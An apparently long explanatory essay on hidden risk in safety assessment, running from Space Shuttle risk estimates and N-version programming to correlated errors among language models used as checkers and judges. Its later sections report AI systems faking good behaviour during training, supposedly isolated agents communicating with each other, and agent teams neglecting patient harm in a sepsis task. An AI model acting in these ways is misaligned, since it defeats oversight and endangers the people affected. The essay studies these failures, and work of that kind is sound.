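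*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports, for example, that in the model the first flight had a 1 in 600 chance of losing its crew to a software error during ascent, even with ejection seats. By the 133rd mission the seats were long gone, but the software had improved so much that the risk from such errors was 1 in 4,400.

The total risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after the first accident cut it by about 40%. In the late 1990s it rose by about 80%, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after the second accident cut it by about 35%, and by the end of the program it was 1 in 90.

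One loss in the first 25 flights is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10, since the chance of one loss or none would be about 27%. The fit is worse over the whole programme. Benjamin and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the retrospective figures, and summing it over all 135 flights gives an expected six or seven lost crews. NASA lost two, and the chance of losing two or fewer would be about 4%. Either the Shuttle was lucky or the retrospective figures are too high. The figures could well be too high, because analysts who know what destroyed two Shuttles will naturally give those causes a high probability.

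### Two hazards that NASA knew about

In January 1986 Challenger broke up during launch, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes how hot gas burned through two rubber O-rings in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. The second ring was a backup for the first, but the cold that morning stiffened both. In February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had punctured the front edge of its wing during launch, and hot gas got in through the hole.

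Benjamin and colleagues attribute both accidents to risks that were underappreciated rather than unknown. Before Challenger, engineers knew that O-rings could fail at low temperatures, and they had seen the rings erode for years, although the original design allowed for no erosion. Before Columbia, they knew that foam could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because nobody had properly tested the models that predicted foam damage. Before Challenger, NASA also assessed risk to the whole system only qualitatively, so a worried engineer had no overall probability to challenge.

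Twenty-four successful flights were weak evidence that the Shuttle's risk was low. If the risk per flight was 1 in 35, as Weatherwax thought, there was an even chance of completing all 24 without a loss. Even at 1 in 10, the chance was 8%.

Benjamin and colleagues add that NASA had largely eliminated unknown failures before the first flight by testing thoroughly and building on older rockets. Orr's history of the flight software shows that some remained. In September 1981, five months after the first flight, a crew was practising an emergency landing in a simulator when all four primary flight computers froze together and a backup system took over. The fault had been present on the first flight, though three engines had to fail at nearly the same moment to trigger it. In August 1984, hours before a planned launch, a hardware test revealed that a timing fault could disrupt the commands for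 dropping the booster rockets and the fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of that fault occurring at one in six, which is higher than the retrospective estimate of a flight's total risk. NASA delayed the launch and corrected the software.

The two kinds of risk need different remedies. NASA could have prevented both accidents by making better use of evidence it already had, but no amount of attention to known hazards would have put the frozen computers on the list. Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless add the two kinds together, because both make the true risk higher than the calculated one, and the sum can be called "hidden risk".

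### Estimating the hidden risk

To estimate what a PRA would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues changed two entries in Hamlin's model. They gave debris strikes and booster failures the low probabilities these had at the end of the programme, as if neither accident had happened. This reduces the risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. By this estimate, the actual risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown, and before the 87th about three times.

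Nobody carried out that PRA, so the factor of five depends on a guess about what an analyst in 1985 would have estimated. Benjamin and colleagues assume that the analyst would have rated the foam and the boosters as safe as they later became, after years of repairs. An analyst who had noticed the eroded O-rings would have left out less of the risk, which would make the factor smaller. If the retrospective figures are double the true risk, the factor falls to about two and a half.

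Other rockets provide more evidence. Benjamin and colleagues list 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, of which 15 flew at least five times. In the first five launches of each of those 15 systems, 21 of 75 failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches on the list was about 7%. When a rocket fails, engineers look for the cause and remove it, so removing causes that nobody had allowed for should account for much of the fall from 28% to 7%.

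That comparison slightly overstates the gap between early and long-run failure rates, because the Soviet Soyuz family accounts for 43% of all the launches but only five of the first 75. Weighting each system equally and leaving out the two that flew 12 times or fewer gives an early failure rate of 25% and a long-run rate of 8%, a ratio of about three instead of four.

Some of the improvement also came from reducing risks that engineers already knew about, and Benjamin and colleagues try to separate the two. For Soyuz they fit one curve to the steep early decline and another to the slow later one, with n as the number of the flight:

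early flights: 0.72 × e^(−0.018n)
later flights: 0.073 × e^(−0.0009n)

They treat the second curve as the known risk. Traced back to the start, it gives a 7.3% chance of failure, while the first curve starts at 72%, so the total risk was about ten times the known risk. Similar reasoning gives a ratio of about three for the American Atlas and one for Delta. Delta had no measurable hidden risk because it was developed from an earlier rocket, Thor, whose early failures had already exposed the problems. No PRA existed for the early rockets, so "known" risk here means the risk that remained after the surprises stopped.

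The early decline has the same exponent, 0.018, for all four vehicles including the Shuttle. At that rate the total risk halves about every 40 flights and falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 125. This smooth decline is hard to reconcile with Hamlin's finding that the Shuttle's risk moved in steps and could go up. On a smooth curve, the risk would have fallen by a third over the first 25 flights, but it hardly changed. Flying reduces hidden risk only when something visibly goes wrong and engineers respond to it, and the O-rings had shown visible problems for years without an adequate response.

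### The margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive a guide for new systems. The margin ratio is the hidden risk divided by the modelled risk, so a ratio of 4 means the total risk is five times the modelled risk.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | All four vehicles after 125 flights |
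| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; open management; no significantly new technology, scaling-up or tight coupling between parts | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology, scaling-up or tight coupling | Atlas |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, scaling-up or tight coupling, but safety first and open management | The Shuttle as it might have been |
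| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology, scaling-up or tight coupling | The Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; very hierarchical management; technology well beyond what the builders understood | Soyuz |

The ratios apply only to a full PRA. An analyst who has knowingly left out fires or human error has to add those first.

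The table looks more systematic than the evidence behind it. Most rows are based on a single vehicle, and one is based on a hypothetical Shuttle. In the 2014 paper by Benjamin and colleagues, this Shuttle had managers who put safety first. In the later version, it had the improvements made after Columbia, but the ratio was still 2. Delta's record implies a ratio of 0, which the table raises to 1. That is a sensible precaution for a new rocket, but the data did not require it.

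If the limit for the total risk is L and the ratio in the table is r, the modelled risk must not exceed L / (1 + r). Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 200 chance of losing a crew, and the new spacecraft falls in the row with a ratio of 4. The modelled risk must then be at most 1 in 1,000, which leaves 4 in 1,000 for everything else. With a ratio of 9, the modelled risk must be at most 1 in 2,000.

These ratios can change which design ranks as safer, unlike the single multiplier from the reactor record. Suppose one spacecraft uses new technology and has a modelled risk of 1 in 1,000, while another uses proven parts and has a modelled risk of 1 in 500. With ratios of 4 and 1, their total risks are 1 in 200 and 1 in 250, so the second is safer despite its higher modelled risk.

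Using a ratio assumes that when engineers reduce the modelled risk, the hidden risk falls in proportion. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that many safety measures protect against more than one hazard. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in space, which could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids as well as from foam. But Benjamin and colleagues concede that a fix aimed narrowly at one modelled scenario does not reduce the hidden risk.

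Suppose a first design has a modelled risk of 1 in 200 and a hidden risk four times as large, 1 in 50. The designers must cut the modelled risk to 1 in 1,000, and they do it by removing listed scenarios one at a time. The hidden risk is still 1 in 50, so the total is about 1 in 48, and the ratio of hidden to modelled risk has risen from 4 to 20. The formula still assumes a ratio of 4, so it gives a total of 1 in 200 and the design passes. The margin works best when the designers don't treat the modelled risk as a target.

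### A distribution for completeness

A fixed ratio also hides how uncertain the correction is. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, suggest treating the PRA result as evidence about the total risk instead of as an estimate of it. They define a completeness factor,

C = P_K / P_T,

where P_K is the probability of failure from known, modelled causes and P_T is the probability of failure from any cause. A margin ratio of r corresponds to C = 1 / (1 + r), so a ratio of 4 means that the model captures 20% of the risk. Since nobody knows C exactly, they give it a probability distribution.

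Their example has three inputs. The prior belief about the total failure probability, before anyone looks at the PRA, has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The completeness factor, C, happens to have the same mean and standard deviation, which they consider about right for a new system built under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Shuttle. The PRA gives a mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For each possible value of the total, they calculate how likely this PRA result would be, averaged over the possible values of C. They then multiply that likelihood by the prior probability of that total. The posterior, or updated belief, has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.08.

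The correction can reverse a decision. If the highest acceptable failure probability were 0.20, the PRA alone would give about 96% confidence that the system passes, but the posterior would give about 95% confidence that it fails.

The answer, 0.32, is close to the prior, 0.30, partly because the two sources of information in this example happened to agree. Dividing the PRA's 0.10 by a completeness of 0.30 gives 0.33. The PRA still contributed to the answer, as reading the distributions as counts of imaginary trials shows. The prior is equivalent to 20 trials with 6 failures and the posterior to 34 trials with 11, so the PRA added the equivalent of 14 trials with 5 failures. By that measure, the prior supplies about 60% of the weight.

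A better test is to change the PRA result and see how much the estimate changes. If the PRA's mean is 0.01 instead of 0.10, with the same relative spread, a simplified version of the calculation gives about 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the original example. Making the modelled risk ten times smaller therefore only roughly halves the estimated total. This makes the method harder to manipulate than a fixed ratio, under which the total would also have fallen tenfold.

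The sceptic is still right that the result depends mostly on judgement, since the completeness factor is a judgement too. The prior and the completeness factor may not be independent. A prior mean of 0.30 is close to the 28% failure rate of early launches, and a completeness of 0.30 fits the margin ratios drawn partly from the same launches. An analyst who took both from that history would count it twice, and the posterior would be too narrow.

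Everett and Dezfuli's best reply is that an ordinary PRA also rests on judgements. Their method gives the same answer as an ordinary PRA if the prior is flat and the completeness is 1. An analyst who reports the PRA result as the risk has therefore assumed that the completeness is 1, which is clearly a bad judgement for a new rocket.

The method counts successful flights as evidence against hidden causes, even when they provide almost no evidence about the modelled ones. In the example, 20 successes in a row would lower the estimate from 0.32 to about 0.20. An analyst can also apply the correction at every level of a fault tree, assigning a lower completeness to parts that use immature technology. This would show engineers where unlisted failures are most likely, which a single number for the whole system cannot do.

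### Do old rockets tell us about new ones?

Most of the evidence comes from rockets designed between the 1950s and the 1970s, several of them adapted from missiles. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this and present the ratios as an indication of typical size rather than a rule. They look for support in other fields. Some hydro-mechanical devices initially failed at up to 12 times their mature rate, and American army equipment such as helicopters and radar at up to six times. Halving these figures to allow for better technology puts total risk at about six and three times the known risk. The reactor record puts it at four or more times the known risk.

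The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The halving is borrowed from the Shuttle, so the results for the devices and the army equipment are not fully independent of it. Benjamin and colleagues also cite a method for predicting human error in which a chronic lack of time makes mistakes five times as likely. But that factor concerns how often people make mistakes, so it is little help in estimating how many kinds of accident a model leaves out.

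Today's analysts have the Shuttle's history to learn from and much better simulations, which should make their lists more complete, but new vehicles depend on far more software. People who build rockets still expect trouble at first. In March 2026 John Honeycutt, who chaired the management team for NASA's Artemis II mission around the Moon, told reporters that historically only one new rocket in two succeeds, according to Scientific American. That rate is lower than on the older list, where 14 of the 19 systems succeeded at the first attempt.

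It seems reasonable to carry over the conclusion that a new and complicated system is probably several times riskier than its PRA indicates. The multiple could be two or five, depending on which old rocket the system most resembles, which is debatable. Managers have a reason to argue for the lower number, because to argue for a higher one they would have to describe their own organisation as rushed and hierarchical.

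### What NASA does with the margin

NASA's official guidance now includes this idea. In the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) call any estimate based only on identified scenarios "systematically non-conservative". They want managers to add an allowance for hidden risk before comparing the total with the limit. In one example, they suppose the total risk is five times the known risk, so a modelled 1% chance of losing the crew becomes 5%.

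For other kinds of project, they suggest looking for warning signs that accompanied past failures. Robotic missions at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, failed or fell short more often when their budgets were small for their complexity. The handbook is guidance, though, and Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett are three of its five authors, so it does not independently confirm their ratios.

A decade earlier, in its report for 2014, NASA's outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had asked for a "healthy margin" between the PRA figure and the minimum acceptable safety. It warned that the real risk of the new Moon rocket and its Orion capsule could be well above the calculated risk, especially on early flights. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports that in February 2026 the panel judged the plan for the Artemis III landing too risky.

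NASA gave the public no risk figure for Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the rocket and capsule, so there was no number to add a margin to. In *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward*, Wattles (2026) quotes Honeycutt as saying of such numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". He explained that they involve guesswork and that one earlier flight provided little evidence. He did give a rough range of 1 in 2 to 1 in 50 for the mission going exactly to plan.

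His caution is understandable, but NASA does have numerical limits. Its inspector general lists crew-loss thresholds of 1 in 30 and 1 in 40 for Artemis and 1 in 200 for a 210-day mission to the space station, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, NASA had put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125. That was a different mission, so the comparison is loose, but a margin ratio of 1 would turn 1 in 125 into about 1 in 62, comfortably within the Artemis limits, while a ratio of 4 would turn it into 1 in 25, which exceeds both. The choice of ratio could therefore decide whether a mission passes.

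*An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”* (Everett, 2026) explains that NASA's safety policy also requires a system that already meets the limit to be made safer until further improvement would require disproportionate sacrifices elsewhere. This gives engineers a reason to keep improving safety when nobody trusts the estimate of total risk. But engineers still need some estimate of how much each change helps, and they can overlook a change that would protect only against unlisted failures.

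Orion's heat shield came back from Artemis I with cracks and missing pieces, and NASA spent more than a year working out why. The agency kept a similar shield for Artemis II and changed the capsule's path back through the atmosphere, which some critics called inadequate. Four astronauts launched on 1 April 2026, on only the rocket's second flight (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*).

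## Separately written programs and separately trained language models that make the same mistakes

The Shuttle's four primary flight computers could freeze together because they all ran the same program. An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write the program from one specification, run every version on each input and use the majority output. Engineers call this N-version programming. In the early 1980s, some of its advocates argued that voting would reduce the need for careful testing, and someone even suggested that customers could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

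These hopes rested on the independence assumption, applied to people: programmers who work separately will make separate mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs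 on a million new cases and compared their output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 expected if they failed independently at these rates. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when less than one such case was expected. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

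Programs written at different universities failed on the same cases, so shared teachers can't be the whole explanation. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. By chance, the two should have failed together less than once. Many other pairs never failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the programs had limited precision, and taking the cosine can erase small differences between angles. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.

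Programs could fail on the same input without sharing a mistake. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about four years later, that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The same awkward inputs happened to trigger both faults.

Experience did not help much either. The student with the most professional experience in real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They also suggest that shared faults are the most likely to survive testing, because the misconceptions behind them are harder to catch with standard checks.

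### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those from the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of test cases, although these may have been unusually hard.

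The critics also thought the task was too small to allow for diversity, because the specification was six pages long and one program needed only 327 lines. A later UCLA experiment had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Both tasks are tiny by industrial standards, and the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms and many of the intermediate results, which left the programmers fewer ways to differ.

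Joseph, one of the former students, also objected to what was counted as a failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions produce similar wrong answers, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, so two different wrong answers would do no harm. An aircraft that loses its flight controls in the air can't stop safely.

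The critics mainly argued that their own experiment had found very few identical faults. But they had counted faults, not coincident failures, and had never tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence. This seems to me to settle the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently, though all these experiments used students, and nobody had shown whether professionals' programs would fail together less often or more.

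### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate development does not produce independent failures. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on x. If two programmers are chosen at random and work without contact, their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives the same variance term as in the example of the two generators, with inputs in place of days. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true of a real problem.

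For a majority vote among N versions, where N is odd and m = (N + 1)/2 is the smallest majority, the chance of failure is the average over all inputs of

Σ C(N, k) θ(x)ᵏ (1 − θ(x))ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to N.

Each term is the chance that exactly k of the N versions fail on that input. An analyst who assumes independence uses the same formula but with the average θ for every input.

In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, which uses hypothetical numbers, about 99% of inputs cause no programmer's program to fail. Each of the rest causes failures in between 1% and 10% of programmers' programs, and the inputs that cause more programs to fail are rarer. A single program then fails about twice in 10,000 runs. To get fewer than one failure in a billion runs, a designer would need five versions if they failed independently, but 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model. The difference is this large even though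 no input causes more than one program in ten to fail.

Majority voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on it, a panel of three has a 65% chance, and a very large panel is nearly certain to fail. Adding versions can therefore make a system less reliable, but only if such inputs account for enough of the total risk, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice.

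The model describes an average over all the teams somebody might have hired. A particular pair of programs may do much better or worse than that average, as the pairs from Virginia and Irvine did. The model is also hard to use for prediction because nobody knows θ for each input, so *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as essentially conceptual.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

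In Eckhardt and Lee's model all the programmers come from one population, so what is hard for one tends to be hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by letting the versions come from different development methods. If method A finds an input hard with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), then

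P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A negative covariance makes the pair fail together less often than it would if the failures were independent, as when one generator is more likely to fail in the cold and another in the heat.

An invented example shows how demanding that is. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A. A program written that way has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the others. Method B has the same failure rates, but its hard 1% may be a different 1%. Programs written by either method then fail, on average, on one input in 1,000.

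| The pair of programs | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Both from method A | 1 in 100,000 × 10, or 1 in 10,000 |
| One from each, with a tenth of the hard inputs in common | 1 in 100,000 |
| One from each, with a hundredth of the hard inputs in common | 1 in 1 million, the independent rate |
| One from each, with no hard inputs in common | Never |

Using a different method can cut the risk of a joint failure by a factor of ten and still leave it ten times higher than if the two methods failed independently. For the risk to fall below the independent rate, the methods must share fewer than one in 100 of their hard inputs. Writing the second program in a different language is unlikely to reduce the overlap that much when the mistake is in geometry.

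### What the extra versions buy

Diversity still helps a good deal. In the Virginia and Irvine experiment, according to Knight and Leveson, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about 18 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one case in a million, roughly a fortieth of the actual rate. In the NASA study, voting among three reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, a factor of 30. A buyer who expects a tenfold or thirtyfold improvement will probably get it, but should not expect the larger improvement calculated by multiplying the failure rates together.

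Airbus and Boeing disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the money. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used it on the A320, A330 and A340 families, although the aircraft did not depend on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have meant restricting conversations between software and system engineers, in which people catch errors in the requirements. Boeing had a reasonable case, because a faulty requirement would affect every version. As of 2001, no catastrophic failures from software design faults had been reported in safety-critical systems with diverse software. That is only weak evidence for diversity, since a good single version would also very rarely fail.

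Sometimes a small difference in state or input is enough to keep identical programs from failing together. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran identical copies of its software on two loosely synchronised machines. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study in which this arrangement survived 82% of software failures, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. When other researchers reran the Virginia and Irvine programs on slightly altered inputs, the chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault.

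No feasible test can show how much dependence remains at the reliability that airliners need. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers completed such a test for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B reactor. By the same arithmetic, the same confidence in a rate below one failure per billion hours requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a manufacturer cannot avoid this problem by testing two versions to a modest standard and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

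### Language models that check language models

Cost used to be the main argument against writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with many versions again. Developers also use language models to grade, supervise and correct other language models. Both uses work best if the models make different mistakes.

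Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. This excludes agreement on correct answers.

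| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm did worse than random picking. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had said the models were related.

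Matching wrong answers are the worst kind for a checker because there is no disagreement to notice. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 4% of questions. If they choose wrong answers at random, they give the same wrong answer on 1.3% of questions. If they agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the figure is 2.4%. It is higher if the models also tend to fail on the same questions, as the student programs did.

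Shared origin explains part of the agreement. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, having the same developer raised it by only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the statistical fit there, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. So a developer who picks the most accurate model as a checker, even from a rival company, is also likely to pick one that makes similar mistakes.

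Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the score is 0.42. A score of zero means no more agreement than independence would give, and one means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues also use the probabilities each model assigns to all the options, so that two nearly undecided models do not count as complete opposites.

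The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and the mistakes of the few models with an unusual architecture did not seem different enough to help much. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

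Both teams also studied models as judges of other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrates more accurate models because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy.

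These figures call for caution. Some wrong options are nearly right, and a good model will choose them more often than obviously wrong ones. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about inputs. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are. The tests were also multiple-choice, and the models date from early 2025 or before and are well behind today's. The trend with capability suggests that newer models share more of their mistakes, but neither study measured them.

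A more unusual checker is not necessarily better if it is also weaker. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which companies used language models to rank applicants. The companies collectively hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different developer, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this simulation. A better checker makes fewer mistakes in total, but a larger share of them will be mistakes that the other model also makes.

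Differences between models do help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The stronger model improved most where the two had initially made different mistakes. Some of the improvement came on questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger one still got wrong when trained on the correct answers instead.

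### Do alignment methods fail together?

AI developers also use several safety methods together. To see whether these would fail at the same time, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which such methods might fail.

The three cheapest methods come out looking much the same. They train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on answers from a weaker model. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three may fail if:

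- capabilities grow too far or too suddenly
- the model learns early on to fake good behaviour
- later training on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general
- judging an answer is no easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

The likeness is unsurprising, since all three adjust the same kind of model through the same kind of training. In Rausand's terms, they share a coupling factor. The methods with different weaknesses tend to cost more or produce less capable systems, so competition pushes developers towards safeguards that fail together.

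Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine two other methods, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which might expose a model that is faking. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty, and it does not depend on anyone judging answers. They say the combination prevents almost all the failure modes, but that both methods are vulnerable to training that generalises in dangerous ways. In 2025 they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose model.

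Dung and Mai make clear that they analyse arguments and report no measurements. A weakness listed for two methods doesn't establish that their failures are correlated. "Generalises badly" could cover several unrelated problems, so two methods that both have it might still fail on different occasions. Nobody can put these entries into a formula like a beta factor, but they show where multiplying failure probabilities would be reckless.

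### Safeguards that change each other's behaviour

Two checkers can also become dependent after installation. They may communicate with each other. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another had communicated. Each checker may also do less because the other is there. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

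If two checkers become less careful because they rely on each other, this can cancel the benefit of having a second one, even if they share no blind spot. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10% of problems. Two such inspectors working independently would miss 1%. If each relies on the other and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, even if their misses are still independent. Testing each inspector alone would show the 10% miss rate but not the increase to 30%.

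Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for shared mistakes in Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases in the test set cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders.

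With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from how its members behaved individually, or even from how the same team did on another task.

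In the transcripts, teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Each coder tended to stay within its assigned part. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was only 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the full gap. For the news task the link was much weaker, and consistent in only one of the five models.

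The 84% may be somewhat too high, because another Claude model labelled the transcripts and knew how each run had ended. It had to quote evidence for every label, but a labeller that knows patients went untreated may still look harder for neglect. The explanation fits the results of the remedies, which don't depend on the labels in the same way.

Most of the obvious remedies did not work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's work, with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about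 the level of a single agent. Nine independent checkers would be safer than one agent, but this arrangement did not give the teams that advantage, and a team that relies on its safety lead will also miss whatever the lead misses.

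## A simulated forest: what optimising against a list of known hazards does

Most of the errors described so far came from things analysts did not know or did not look for. Such errors do more harm when designers build the best-scoring of many designs. This is hard to observe in a real reactor or rocket, because nobody knows the true risk. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true risk and can change it once the design is finished.

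In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), the physicist Carlson and the control engineer Doyle studied optimisation against known hazards in a simulated forest. The title is their term for systems that somebody, or natural selection, has tuned to produce as much as possible despite a known set of hazards. They argued that such systems cope very well with those hazards and badly with others.

### Planting for the expected sparks

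Their shorter account, published in 2000 under nearly the same title, uses a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds a tree. One spark lands on the grid. Nothing burns if it hits an empty site, but if it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the whole connected patch. The yield is the share of sites that still have trees afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark might land. Planting more trees raises the potential harvest but also joins patches together, so the empty sites matter as firebreaks.

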